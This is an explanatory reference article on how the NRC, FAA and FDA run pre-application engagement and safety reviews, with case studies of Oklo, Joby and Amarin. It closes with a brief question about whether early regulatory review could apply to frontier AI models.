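# Pre-Application Engagement in Safety Licensing, and Whether It Could Work for AI

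## How a safety review is timed and what starting early changes

Pre-application engagement is contact between a developer and a safety regulator about a specific product before the developer files a formal application. Makers of nuclear reactors, aircraft, drugs and medical devices do it because they generally cannot operate or sell their products until a regulator agrees. The contact may range from one meeting to years of work in which the regulator's specialists read draft designs and approve some of the methods behind them. In the formal review that follows, the regulator examines the filed application and reaches a decision. The official count of how long this takes, called the review clock, starts at a defined event, such as acceptance of the application.

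People usually hope that early contact will shorten the formal review, and it may well do so. But a review can get shorter on the official clock while the reviewers do as much work as before and the product reaches its users no sooner. This can happen because of what the clock counts, which differs a good deal among the three US agencies that review these products.

### Three regulators and their clocks

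The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes. On the older route, a company needs a construction permit first and a separate operating licence later. On the newer one, available since 1989, a combined licence covers both construction and operation, but the plant can start up only after the NRC has verified that the owner completed the inspections and tests in the licence. The NRC can also certify a reactor design without a specific site, or approve a site without a specific design.

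The NRC starts timing a safety review when its acceptance review ends, not when the application is filed. In the acceptance review, staff check whether the application contains enough to review. Timing stops when the staff issue their final safety evaluation. The NRC now allows 18 months for construction permits, licences and design certifications. In April 2024, its schedule still allowed 36 months for a construction permit and 42 for certifying a light-water design, the conventional type, cooled by ordinary water.

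The 18 months exclude pre-application work and the acceptance review. They also exclude the Commission's decision, which comes after the staff finish their evaluation, and the public hearing that the law requires before a construction permit. (Under the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), the agency has had more latitude since May in how it runs such hearings.) Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, the presidential order behind the cut, asked for a stricter limit of 18 months from "the first required step in the regulatory process" to the final decision on a new reactor. The NRC has left that deadline to a future rulemaking. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Makeover*, a summary of the order, the deadline should pause only for a failure by the applicant.

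The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates, which approve an aircraft's design; a separate production certificate covers its manufacture. Before issuing a type certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the applicable requirements, or that other factors provide equivalent safety where it falls short, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. To apply under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the applicant needs to send only a form, a three-view drawing and whatever preliminary data it has.

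After the aircraft maker applies, it and the FAA fix the certification basis, which is the set of safety requirements that this particular aircraft must meet. They also agree the means of compliance, which is the test, analysis or inspection that will show that the design meets each requirement. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, and these two steps fill the second and third. An aircraft maker therefore does after filing much of what a reactor developer would do before it, so "pre-application" is a poor basis for comparing the two industries. However, *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* (2017), which the FAA prepared with the trade associations AIA, AEA and GAMA, places the first familiarisation meetings before the application, in the conceptual design phase.

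The time limit in the aviation rules applies to the applicant and is not a measure of how fast the FAA works. An application lasts five years for a transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners, and three years for other types, unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. During that time, the applicant must broadly meet the requirements in force on the day it applied. If it runs over, it can reapply under current rules or extend the old application and meet the requirements in force on a date no more than five (or three) years before the certificate is issued. The limit keeps slow projects from reaching the market under outdated rules.

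The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may market drugs and medical devices. For a drug with a new active ingredient, or a new biological product, the agency first takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to file. It then aims to act within six months on a priority application and within ten on a standard one, so the company waits about eight or twelve months in total. The review itself begins when the FDA receives the application, according to the agency's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. For new applications that involve no new active ingredient, the six or ten months also start on receipt.

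The drug clock stops when the FDA takes an "action", which need not be an approval. The FDA may instead send the company a list of deficiencies, and a resubmission then starts a new clock of two or six months. The goals do not count the time the company spends preparing its answer. An agency can therefore meet nearly all its deadlines even when many applications are not approved in the first cycle. Among fiscal 2024 applications for new active ingredients and biological products, the FDA acted on time on 38 of the 40 with priority status. By its preliminary count, only 76 per cent of that year's priority applications and 68 per cent of standard ones won approval in the first cycle.

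The FDA counts review time for devices in two ways, and its annual device report lists goals for decisions separately from goals for total time to decision. 510(k) clearance is the route for a device that closely resembles one already on the market. *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a comparison of fee agreements by the consultancy Innolitics, gives a 510(k) goal of 90 "FDA days" for 95 per cent of submissions. The total-time goal also includes the "industry days" that companies use, and it fell from 128 days to 112 by fiscal 2025. Actual times have been longer. MedTech Dive, citing the investment bank BTIG, put the average 510(k) clearance at about 156 days in the first half of 2026. Premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, averaged about 599 days against a goal of 285. The averages and goals aren't exactly comparable, since the goals cover decisions and BTIG counted approvals and clearances,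 but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of about 300 days.

### Four measures that can move separately

Official review time is the time counted on the review clock. Total elapsed time runs from the first working contact about the product to the final decision, including every pause. Reviewer effort is the number of hours the regulator's staff work on the review, both before and after filing. Delay to launch is the time between the day the product could have entered use without a review and the day it does.

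Elapsed time is the easiest of these to find but also the easiest to misread. Duke Energy applied for a combined licence for two reactors at its William States Lee III site in South Carolina on 13 December 2007. The NRC completed its acceptance review 74 days later and issued the licence on 19 December 2016, according to an NRC table of applications. The dates do not show how much of those nine years the staff spent reviewing and how much they spent waiting. The FAA gives a range of five to nine years for certifying a new aircraft type and three to five for an amended certificate. It took about five years to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, from January 2012 to March 2017, but Boeing was still developing the aircraft for much of that time.

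A review can last years without taking much staff time. AOPA's *The Road Less Traveled*, an article from the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes a 2003 industry estimate that certifying a medium-complexity business jet took 16,000 FAA staff-hours over five years. That is 3,200 hours a year, or fewer than two people working full time. Assigning four people would not have halved the time, because the manufacturer still had to design, build and fly the jet. The NRC charges for its staff's time by the hour. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* gives the fiscal 2026 rate as $337, with a reduced rate of $154 for certain work on advanced reactors. The reduced rate also covers pre-applicants, so they still pay for early attention, but at a discount.

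Developers care most about how much a review delays launch, which no agency's review clock measures. The delay depends on what else the developer would have been doing during the review. A five-year aircraft certification may add only months if the manufacturer needed most of that time anyway. An eight-month review of a finished drug can add nearly eight months, because the company has little left to do except wait. A long review that runs alongside development can therefore delay launch less than a short one that begins when development ends.

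### How early work shortens the formal review

The most obvious gain from starting early is that the review can overlap with design. Design takes years, and if reviewers use some of that time to study the parts that are already settled, they have less to do when the application arrives. The NRC's *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), a draft staff paper that agency management had not approved, describes this as the equivalent of licensing in stages. One of the main tools for this is the topical report, a document on one safety subject that the NRC can approve for later applications to cite. The staff can then rely on that earlier finding when they review the full application and spend their time on the rest.

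Reviewers also have to learn the design. If they have never seen a passive cooling system, which works without pumps, they may need to write new guidance on how to review it. The NRC staff wanted developers to point out such features early so that reviewers could finish learning about them before the timed review began.

Reviewers don't have the power to settle some disputes. A reactor developer may want a smaller emergency planning zone than the rules assume, or fewer armed guards. Such requests can need an exemption, and the larger ones can need a policy decision from the commissioners. If the developer raises the matter two years ahead, the commissioners can deliberate while the engineers continue designing. If it comes up during the formal review, the schedule may slip. The FAA and its industry co-authors make a similar case for settling the certification basis early. A requirement that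 surfaces late may mean changing a prototype instead of a drawing.

Finally, starting early improves the application. The NRC staff proposed to read a draft at least six months before filing and tell the developer what was missing. They thought that after thorough preparation the acceptance review might take as little as two weeks. Some gaps can cause long delays if they are found late. If a reactor site has a threatened species and the application lacks data on it, the developer may have to wait for the right season to collect the data, and extra reviewer hours can't shorten that wait.

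For this reason, the 2021 draft offered developers who completed the whole programme a review at least six months shorter than the standard schedule. The NRC's *Identify a Preliminary Timeline for your Application*, last updated in March 2026, is vaguer. It refers to reviews "several months shorter", depending on the complexity of the design and on the developer not changing it significantly during the review. The six-month figure may no longer hold, since it was a sixth of the old 36-month schedule for a construction permit but would be a third of the present 18-month schedule. These documents explain why the programme should shorten reviews but don't measure whether it does.

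### Work saved and work moved

Some of the time saved in the official review is only moved to before the review begins. The NRC's current schedules do not apply to topical reports from pre-applicants. If its staff spend a year on such a report and the later formal review then takes six months less, official review time falls by six months, but total elapsed time and reviewer effort may both rise. The developer could still benefit if it needed the extra year for design work anyway. But moving work earlier does not by itself reduce the amount of work, which matters to a regulator with a fixed staff.

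A simple model, this reference's own illustration, separates the review work left after filing from the total. Let W be the review work that a product would need with no early start, and f the share of it that reviewers attempt early. Let s be the carry-over, the share of early review work that still applies to the final product. Reviewers do fW before filing, and fsW of that carries over. The work left after filing is then W(1 − fs). Adding the early work gives a total of W(1 + f(1 − s)).

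Take W as 100 reviewer-weeks and f as 0.6.

| Case | Reviewer-weeks before filing | Left after filing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early review | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Early review, s = 0.9 | 60 | 46 | 106 |
| Early review, s = 0.4 | 60 | 76 | 136 |

With high carry-over, early review is worthwhile because it removes more than half the work of the formal review and adds 6 reviewer-weeks overall. With low carry-over, the formal review still shrinks by about a quarter, but 36 of the 60 early weeks are wasted. Removing one reviewer-week from the formal review takes 1/s weeks of early work, or about 1.1 weeks when carry-over is high and 2.5 when it is low. Carry-over falls mostly because of design drift, meaning changes in the product between the early review and the version that the regulator finally approves.

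In this model early review never reduces total work, which is too pessimistic, because familiar reviewers and a cleaner application should make W itself smaller. With f still at 0.6, W would have to fall by about 6 per cent for the regulator to break even when s is 0.9, which sounds achievable. When s is 0.4, it would have to fall by more than 26 per cent, which would be hard to achieve through better paperwork. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it counts no work for checking which early findings still hold. Reviewer-weeks also do not translate directly into calendar weeks. Four people might complete 46 reviewer-weeks of work in twelve weeks, but only if the applicant answers their questions promptly, and adding reviewers would not shorten a hearing.

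In AI, a frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Reviewers might be able to examine such a model in depth without delaying its release if they could see training plans and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developer saves during training. Whether this would work depends largely on s, the extent to which findings about an unfinished model still hold for the released version.

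## Early meetings and written feedback

Most early contact with a regulator produces advice rather than approval. The developer describes what it plans to do, and the regulator's staff point out what seems to be missing or unlikely to work. This costs much less than a formal review. However, the developer can ignore the advice, and the regulator can usually revise it. The advice also loses most of its value if the developer later files something different from what it described.

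### The NRC's lighter tools

A reactor developer usually begins with a voluntary letter of intent, which describes the project and gives a rough timetable. According to the NRC's *Pre-application Process*, the staff create a project number and start billing once a company asks for feedback on any subject, even if it has not sent a letter.

The developer then writes a regulatory engagement plan. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Development of a Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2018), a working draft from the industry's US trade association, suggests including the type of licence the developer wants, the unusual features of the design, any NRC policy that might have to change, and perhaps the dates of planned submissions. The developer can also explain in the plan how it will tell NRC staff when any of this changes. The plan may record what the two sides have agreed about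 the approach and schedule, but it is voluntary and is not part of the application.

The developer then introduces the project to the NRC staff and the public at a kickoff meeting. After that, the technical discussion happens mostly through white papers. In a white paper, the developer sets out a topic on which it wants the staff's opinion, such as a new way of choosing which accidents to analyse, and the staff reply with comments. If the developer wants approval of a method, it has to submit a topical report instead.

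In a regulatory gap analysis, the developer compares its design with the NRC's rules to identify which rules apply, where it will need an exemption, and which features no existing rule covers. The NRC wrote many of its requirements for large water-cooled reactors, so they may not suit a small reactor cooled by liquid metal.

In an audit, the staff read the developer's internal documents and question its engineers. This helps them understand the design and work out what they still need in writing. But they can't base a safety finding on something they saw in an audit unless the developer also submits it formally.

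The readiness assessment comes last, when the staff read a draft application and look for gaps and for problems that might complicate the review.

Much of this happens in public. The Nuclear Energy Institute advised developers to assume that the NRC would publish anything they sent unless they had specifically marked it as not for publication. Even an email may end up in the agency's public document system. Companies can ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets and other commercial information, but they have to justify the request and the staff can refuse it. Meetings that are only about planning and scheduling may be closed.

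### A device Pre-Submission from request to minutes

For medical devices, the FDA's main tool is the Pre-Submission, a written request for feedback before an application. The agency's guidance *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (May 2025) describes the process in detail.

A company that has designed an implant can ask the FDA whether its planned tests will support an application. The company sends a description of the device and its intended use, a summary of earlier contact, the type of application it plans to file, and its questions. The FDA recommends no more than seven to ten questions, on at most four substantial topics, because it has found longer requests hard to answer well. It also prefers to receive one request at a time for each device, since the answer to one question may change the answer to another. The agency estimates that preparing a request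 takes 137 hours on average.

The questions need to be specific. The company might describe a fatigue test for the implant, explain why it chose that number of loading cycles, and ask whether the FDA has concerns. If the company sends a test plan without a question, it will probably get general comments. The FDA will not design the study for the company, because it lacks the staff.

The FDA also will not review data in advance or judge a draft of the application. If preliminary results are hard to interpret, the company may ask a specific question about them, but it can't send in a full set of results and ask whether they are good enough. NRC staff, by contrast, will read a draft application in a readiness assessment. The FDA's limit keeps the Pre-Submission from becoming an unofficial first round of the formal review, but the company may not learn until it files that the FDA finds its evidence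 weak.

A request for feedback is hard to time. The FDA finds its advice most effective before testing starts, while the company can still change the plan. But it warns that it may be too early to ask about performance tests if the company still expects to change the technology.

Once the FDA has a complete request, the process runs to a timetable:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The review clock starts |
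| By day 15 | Staff accept the request or tell the company what is missing |
| By day 30 | The two sides agree a meeting date |
| By day 70 | The FDA sends written answers, at least five days before any meeting |
| Usually days 70 to 75 | They meet, normally for an hour |
| Within 15 days of the meeting | The company sends draft minutes |
| Within another 30 days | The FDA accepts or edits them |
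| 15 days after any edits | The minutes become final unless the company objects |

If the staff find the request incomplete, the count of days restarts when the company sends the missing material. If each step takes the full time allowed, the company has the written answers by day 70 and can start work on them, though the minutes don't become final until around day 135.

A company that is satisfied with the written answers can cancel the meeting, and those answers become the official record. If the meeting goes ahead, the company shouldn't expect FDA staff to comment on new material, because they will not have had time to study it. Nobody may record the discussion. The minutes summarise the agreements and the follow-up work without attributing remarks to individuals. If the company disputes an important point in the minutes, the two sides hold a call limited to what the minutes should contain,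 and the FDA then either corrects them or notes that the disagreement remains. If the company disagrees with the advice itself, it can send another request.

Companies with simpler questions can just email or phone the FDA, and the new guidance gives more detail on when they can do this (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA final guidance adds more details to Q-Sub program*). A reviewer can answer informally if the question needs no background documents and no help from colleagues.

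The process is also much more private than the NRC's. The FDA keeps even the existence of a Pre-Submission confidential, as far as disclosure law allows, although the public can request the minutes under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Meetings during drug development

Drug companies can meet the FDA at several fixed points. Before testing a new drug in people, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND). At a pre-IND meeting, it can ask whether its laboratory and animal studies are enough to support a first human trial and whether the planned trial looks sensible. It can meet the agency again after phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and after phase 2, which looks for the right dose and early signs that the drug works. A last meeting before the marketing application covers what the company plans to file.

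The end-of-phase-2 meeting probably has the highest financial stakes. Phase 3 trials are large, often take years, and provide most of the evidence for approval. If the FDA thinks a trial measures the wrong outcome or uses the wrong comparison group, the company can fix the design cheaply before it enrols patients, but afterwards it may have to run the trial again.

BIO (2025), a white paper from the US biotechnology trade association, describes how these meetings work. There are also meetings for programmes that have stalled, for general questions, and for narrow issues that involve only a few specialists. Companies may ask up to ten questions. For the scheduled milestone meetings, they send their background documents 30 to 50 days ahead. They can request a meeting in person, by video or by phone, or just a written response. The FDA can also reply only in writing even if the company wanted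 a meeting. BIO's members dislike this when the reply is unclear or misses the point of the question, because they can't ask the FDA to clarify.

The number of meetings limits how much attention each one gets. If an agency offers early advice to everyone, applicants can end up waiting for that advice before they wait for formal review. The FDA held more than 4,000 formal drug meetings in fiscal 2023. At a workshop the following year, it reported meeting 6 of its 14 performance goals for them, and the final count was 11 of 22. It missed some goals by only a few percentage points, and FDA staff said that performance was improving. BIO has an interest in complaining, since its members pay the fees that support the programme, but these figures come from the FDA.

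### How far the advice binds the regulator

Of these forms of advice, the device Pre-Submission comes with the clearest commitment. The FDA intends not to change its feedback as long as the later application matches what the company described and no important new issue of safety or effectiveness has come up, such as a risk found by new research or a change in the standard of care. The FDA is also no longer held to its advice if the company significantly changes the device's technology, intended use or labelling. If the agency changes its feedback, it says it will acknowledge the change and document the reasons, with management's agreement. If a study has not begun within a year of the FDA's advice on its design, the FDA recommends that the company check whether the advice still applies.

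This commitment appears in guidance, which the company cannot enforce in court, and it does not promise approval. The FDA answers only the questions in the request, so its silence on another topic doesn't mean that there is no problem. The company may ignore the advice, but its application should then explain why.

BIO tells drug companies to accept that early advice might change as the programme takes shape. A pre-IND meeting takes place before the first human trial, and that trial may reveal a side effect that makes the original plan for later trials unsuitable.

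The NRC's lighter tools commit it to less. Its staff comment on white papers but may reach a different view when they see the full application. They also keep the readiness assessment separate from the official acceptance review, so they may refuse an application they have already read in draft.

A good reason to keep early advice weak is that a regulator that could never revise it would be reluctant to give any until the design was nearly complete, when advice is much less useful. The FDA's approach for devices seems a reasonable compromise, because the agency ties its advice to a particular description of the product and says beforehand what would change that advice.

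### Whether the advice helps

The FDA says early contact about devices may improve later applications and shorten total review times. That is plausible, but the agency is describing its own programme, and the benefit is hard to measure. For drugs, one could compare approval rates between companies that follow a regulator's advice on their trials and companies that don't.

Such a comparison would probably exaggerate the effect of the advice, because companies decide for themselves whether to follow it. A company with a promising drug and plenty of money can afford the larger trial that the regulator wants, while a struggling one may run a smaller trial that it can pay for. The first company would be more likely to win approval even if the advice were useless. Regulators may also favor a trial that follows their own advice.

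Other biases work in the opposite direction. Companies may be more likely to seek advice about difficult drugs, which would hide some of the benefit of asking. Studies that start from filed applications also leave out every drug that a company dropped after a discouraging meeting. Dropping a bad drug early could be one of the most valuable results of advice, but approval rates don't measure that, or whether advice got drugs to patients sooner.

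For devices, it is hard even to count who received advice, because the FDA links a Pre-Submission to the later application only if the company mentions it in the cover letter. The agency warns that a device without this link may be missing from future studies of the programme. If researchers count it as having had no early advice, they will underestimate the difference between devices that had advice and those that did not.

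### Oklo's two attempts

Oklo, a Californian company, had many early meetings with the NRC about its Aurora reactor, but the NRC never fully reviewed its first application. Before applying, Oklo discussed subjects including the reactor core, accident risks, security and emergency planning with NRC staff. It also took part in a pilot of a new industry method for choosing which accidents to analyse and which equipment to treat as important for safety. On 11 March 2020, it applied for a combined licence to build and operate Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory, but the application used a different method.

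The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) explains why the early contact had helped so little. Oklo had given the staff only limited information about its final design, had not worked their feedback into the application, and had changed the design or its safety basis after some of the meetings. In the earlier model's terms, carry-over was low. The staff had approved Oklo's quality assurance programme, but it was still unclear whether that programme applied to the reactor in the application.

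The staff found many gaps in the application when it arrived. Normally they would have listed them and given Oklo up to about six months to fill them before accepting the application. Instead, they accepted it in June 2020 and split the review into two steps. They hoped to settle four basic issues in the first five months and then set a schedule for the rest.

Oklo and the staff never finished the first step. Oklo had to justify its choice of the maximum credible accident, the worst accident it considered believable for the design, and explain how it had classified its equipment. The company said the reactor needed no safety-grade equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material, and the staff wanted to see the analysis behind that claim. They held public meetings, sent written questions and audited Oklo's internal documents, but in November they told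 the company that its answers were still not enough. In December, Oklo asked them to pause.

In July 2021, Oklo tried again with two topical reports, one on each unresolved issue. NRC staff found that both described concepts rather than repeatable methods. Oklo revised them in October. On 6 January 2022, nearly 22 months after Oklo applied, the NRC rejected both reports as incomplete and denied the application for missing information. It did not rule on whether Aurora was safe, and Oklo was free to apply again.

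The letter is the NRC's defence of its own decision, so it isn't a neutral account of who was to blame. But even by this account, the staff's flexibility helped Oklo little. If the staff had refused to accept the application in June 2020, the company would have had a clear answer 19 months earlier.

Oklo prepared more thoroughly for its second attempt. The NRC's project page, *Oklo Aurora Powerhouse*, lists eight white papers from 2022 and 2023, all of which received feedback. One was about safety classification, which the first application had failed to resolve. Judging by the dates encoded in its document numbers, the NRC typically took about three months to reply, somewhat longer than the 70 days the FDA allows itself for a Pre-Submission.

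Oklo then asked for a readiness assessment of the first part of a new application, which it planned to file in two phases. This part mainly covered the site, environmental effects, company finances and emergency plans. The assessment began on 31 March 2025, and the staff reported just over three months later, after an extension Oklo had requested. The NRC's *Report on Limited Scope Preapplication Readiness Assessment* (2025) sorted the staff's observations into missing information, points that needed more support, and other matters that could slow the review. For example, the draft appeared to leave out some key permits, and it lacked details of the transmission line the plant would need.

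These are useful things to learn before filing, but the first application failed because of a different kind of problem. The staff had seen only one of the safety report's 24 planned chapters, and most of the design information was due in the second phase, so they drew no conclusion about whether they could accept the full report. They also warned that parts of the first phase relied on methods Oklo would not describe until the second, so later changes could force the staff to repeat work.

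In December 2025, the NRC still listed Aurora as a pre-application project, with two topical reports and an audit under way. It has since approved one of the reports, which sets out the main safety and performance requirements for the design. Oklo (2026) announced in May that the review had taken less than half the traditional time, a comparison made by the company, not the NRC.

Meanwhile, Oklo has taken Aurora through a Department of Energy pilot programme, in which the department authorises advanced reactors itself. The department approved Aurora's preliminary safety analysis in June. According to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026), Oklo is still pursuing NRC licences for future commercial operation. The department has also cleared a separate Oklo test reactor in Texas to operate, as World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported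 in November. That reactor started up less than a year after groundbreaking, but without an NRC licence, so its speed isn't evidence that the NRC's early meetings work.

In its results that month, Oklo (2026) still listed obtaining NRC approvals as a business risk. Even if the NRC reviews Aurora quickly, it will be hard to tell how much the better preparation helped, because the design and the review schedule have also changed. The first application was for a micro-reactor, while the current design produces up to 75 megawatts of electricity, and the NRC has since halved its standard schedule.

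## Agreeing the safety requirements before the evidence exists

Early advice can help a developer avoid obvious mistakes, but it does not settle what the developer will have to prove about the product. The FAA and an aircraft maker go further by agreeing in writing, before most of the testing, which requirements apply to the design and what evidence will show that it meets each one. The FDA can make a similar agreement about a single drug trial. Both agencies keep some power to depart from what they agreed, and each has done so after a company had built its plans around an agreement.

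### From the first briefing to the certification plan

Suppose a company is designing a nine-seat airplane with battery-powered motors. It starts with familiarisation meetings, where its engineers show FAA staff the design and point out anything unusual, such as the high-voltage wiring between the batteries and the motors. AIA, AEA, GAMA and FAA expect this early phase to produce a preliminary certification basis, a plan for resolving critical issues, and a core team that will stay with the project.

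The company then applies. The FAA acknowledges the application, opens a project and names its own team. At a meeting called the preliminary type certification board, FAA engineers, test pilots and project managers then go through the design with the company and sort the requirements. Most of the rules for small airplanes will apply as written. Some won't fit an electric motor, and the two sides may disagree about what others require.

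Once the FAA and the company agree on which requirements apply, known as the certification basis, the company proposes a way to show that it meets each one, known as a means of compliance. It can use laboratory, ground or flight tests, as well as analysis, design review and inspection. For the wiring, it might propose a test in a low-pressure chamber, because electricity jumps gaps more easily in thin air. If FAA specialists doubt that the chamber represents real conditions, the company wants to know before it builds the test rig.

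Agreeing on requirements early matters more for small airplanes than it used to, because the FAA has made its rules for them performance-based. These rules state the result a design must achieve and let the company propose how to show that it does. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found delays in the first reviews under the new rules. FAA staff were unsure how much detail to ask for. When a requirement is broad, agreeing on it early may only postpone the argument until the company proposes its tests.

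The company puts all this into a project-specific certification plan. The FAA's *Enhanced Project Specific Certification Plan (ePSCP) Guide* (2021) describes a plan that covers the design, a safety assessment, the schedule and the certification basis. It also includes a compliance checklist, a list of the reports the company will deliver, and a procedure for resolving disputes. The company can submit an incomplete plan but must finish it before the implementation phase, when it carries out the agreed tests and analysis.

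When the FAA concurs with the plan, it commits staff to the project. But its concurrence does not oblige it to issue a certificate, and regulations and FAA policy override the plan if they conflict with it. If the company changes the scope, the schedule or a means of compliance, it must revise the plan and ask the FAA to concur again. An agreed plan offers little protection if the company changes the design without updating the plan, which was part of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

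### Where the existing rules do not fit

The FAA and the company work through difficult points in issue papers. Each paper covers one subject and records the problem, the FAA's position, the company's position and eventually the conclusion, so neither side has to rely on memory years later. The G-1 issue paper records the certification basis, including environmental standards such as noise limits. The G-2 covers how the company will show that the design complies with that basis and how the FAA will determine that it does. Other papers cover single technical questions, such as how to test an unfamiliar battery.

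Some of these discussions end in a departure from the ordinary rules:

| Tool | When the FAA uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Special condition | The design has a novel feature that the rules don't adequately cover | Adds a requirement for that product |
| Exemption | The company asks for relief from a rule, and the FAA finds that granting it is in the public interest | Lifts the requirement, often with conditions |
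| Equivalent safety finding | The design does not meet a rule literally, but other features make up for it | Accepts another way of reaching the same level of safety |

GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026) describes a special condition for a problem similar to the wiring problem above. The manufacturer Safran applied for approval of an electric engine, and the FAA found that its engine standards did not adequately cover high-voltage wiring. It therefore required Safran to protect the wiring between the motor and its controller against discharges that could start a fire. Safran still had to meet all other applicable engine standards.

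Writing much the same condition for one manufacturer after another takes time. In June 2026, the FAA proposed incorporating the approvals it grants most often into its standards for transport aircraft (Ryan, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, 2026). The agency expects that this would reduce the time and cost of certification because fewer special conditions, exemptions and equivalent safety findings would be needed (Flying, *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process*). In October, the transportation secretary called for faster approvals (Ryan, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*, 2026), but the FAA still had no date for a final rule.

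### How long the rules stay fixed

14 CFR 21.17 keeps the rules broadly fixed for the three or five years that an application lasts, because an agreed certification basis would be of little use if every new regulation could change it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026) notes that many projects take longer and that developers may need one or more extensions.

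Suppose the company with the electric airplane applied on 1 March 2026 and the FAA is ready to issue the certificate on 1 June 2030. The three years allowed for a small airplane have run out. If the company extends its application, it must meet the rules in force on a date it chooses, which can't be earlier than 1 June 2027. Those include any relevant rules that took effect after it applied. If testing delays the certificate by another six months, the earliest date the company can choose also moves six months later, and it may have to meet a new rule.

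The freeze protects the company from new regulations, but gives it much less protection if the FAA decides that a different set of existing regulations should apply, as it did with Joby.

### Joby's air taxi

Joby Aviation is developing an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and then tilts its propellers forward to fly like an airplane. It applied for a type certificate in 2018. By the end of 2020, Joby and the FAA had signed a G-1 that treated the aircraft as a small airplane, with special conditions for its unusual features.

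In spring 2022, the FAA changed how it would certify aircraft of this kind, classing them as powered-lift, a category for machines that take off like helicopters and cruise on wings. The FAA had defined the category about two decades earlier but had never written airworthiness standards for it. Joby's aircraft therefore had to go through the "special class" process, in which the FAA assembles criteria for each product from its standards for other aircraft, engines and propellers.

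AVweb's *With DOT Audit Ongoing, FAA Reverses On eVTOL Certification Criteria* cited a Reuters report that an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general had prompted the change. The audit, published in June 2023, found that the FAA had made limited progress for over four years in deciding which certification path to use. Agency staff could not agree, and the eventual change surprised the industry. The FAA accepted all four of the audit's recommendations.

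If the audit is right, Joby signed its G-1 while the FAA was still arguing internally about the question the G-1 was supposed to settle. Joby could hardly have prevented this by preparing better, because its agreement was with the project team, and the agency as a whole hadn't decided.

It is less clear how much work Joby had to redo. The FAA said at the time that the developers' existing work remained valid and that the change should not delay them. Joby signed a revised G-1 that summer. The criteria the FAA eventually issued for the aircraft include elements of its standards for small airplanes, engines and propellers, so much of the technical content probably carried over.

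But the new path added steps. The FAA published draft criteria for Joby's aircraft in November 2022 and the final version in March 2024, more than three years after the first G-1. Even final criteria did not settle the means of compliance. In its criteria for a similar air taxi from Joby's competitor Archer (Federal Register, 2024), the FAA said it had not yet accepted any industry consensus standards for powered-lift aircraft, so Archer would have to get its means of compliance accepted through issue papers.

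One manufacturer told GAO that the switch had made certification less predictable. Neither GAO nor the inspector general's summary gives an estimate of the rework in months or engineering hours, so they provide no figures to support either the claim that the switch caused major rework or the FAA's claim that it should cause no delay.

When the FAA changed course, Joby, Archer and a third developer, Beta, had all said they expected certification in 2024, according to AVweb. As of July 2026, the FAA had not certified any aircraft of this kind, the Congressional Research Service noted. The reclassification may explain some of the delay, but other causes are likely. The companies still had a great deal of building and testing to do, and four of the seven manufacturers that GAO interviewed complained that the FAA had too few experts in electric propulsion. The agency said in March 2026 that staff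 shortages were not holding these projects up.

Some developers also seem to have applied too early. FAA officials and one manufacturer told GAO that new companies wanted to use documents such as the G-1 as milestones for raising money. Investors value an early agreement with a regulator even if the design isn't ready for it, which gives start-ups a reason to seek one too soon. The regulator then has to spend time on requirements for an aircraft that may change.

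Joby and Archer are still ahead of most of their competitors. Since 2018, the FAA has received 14 projects for electric aircraft that take off vertically, one of which the applicant later cancelled. By March 2026, it had issued special class criteria only for Joby and Archer. Officials expect the process to get easier as they gain experience and publish standard criteria, and in July 2025 the FAA issued general guidelines for powered-lift aircraft. If the officials are right, Joby and Archer have done much of the work on requirements that later applicants can reuse.

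### The FDA's agreement on a trial design

The closest equivalent for drugs is the special protocol assessment. A company sends the FDA the full protocol for a planned study, often a phase 3 trial, and asks whether the design is adequate. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. Any written agreement covers matters such as which patients can enrol, what the trial will measure and how the company will analyse the data. The agreement does not guarantee approval, which still depends on the trial's results.

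This agreement binds the FDA more tightly than its feedback on a device Pre-Submission, because the commitment is in federal law. After the trial begins, the company and the agency can agree in writing to change it. Otherwise, the FDA can withdraw only if the director of the reviewing division finds that an important scientific problem, essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective, has emerged since testing began. Under FDA guidance, the company can also lose the agreement if it departs from the protocol or gave the agency false or incomplete information.

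Amarin, which makes a purified fish-oil drug called Vascepa, lost such an agreement in October 2013. The FDA had already approved Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to the much larger group of people whose triglycerides were still high even though they took statins, the standard cholesterol drugs. It ran a 12-week trial, ANCHOR, under the agreed protocol, and Vascepa lowered triglycerides as hoped.

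Meanwhile, large trials of other drugs that alter blood fats had failed to show that adding them to statins prevented more heart attacks and strokes than statins alone. The FDA concluded that it could no longer treat lower triglycerides as sufficient evidence that these patients would benefit. Its outside advisers voted nine to two against approving the wider use on the evidence then available. The agency withdrew the agreement about two weeks later, and Amarin appealed unsuccessfully.

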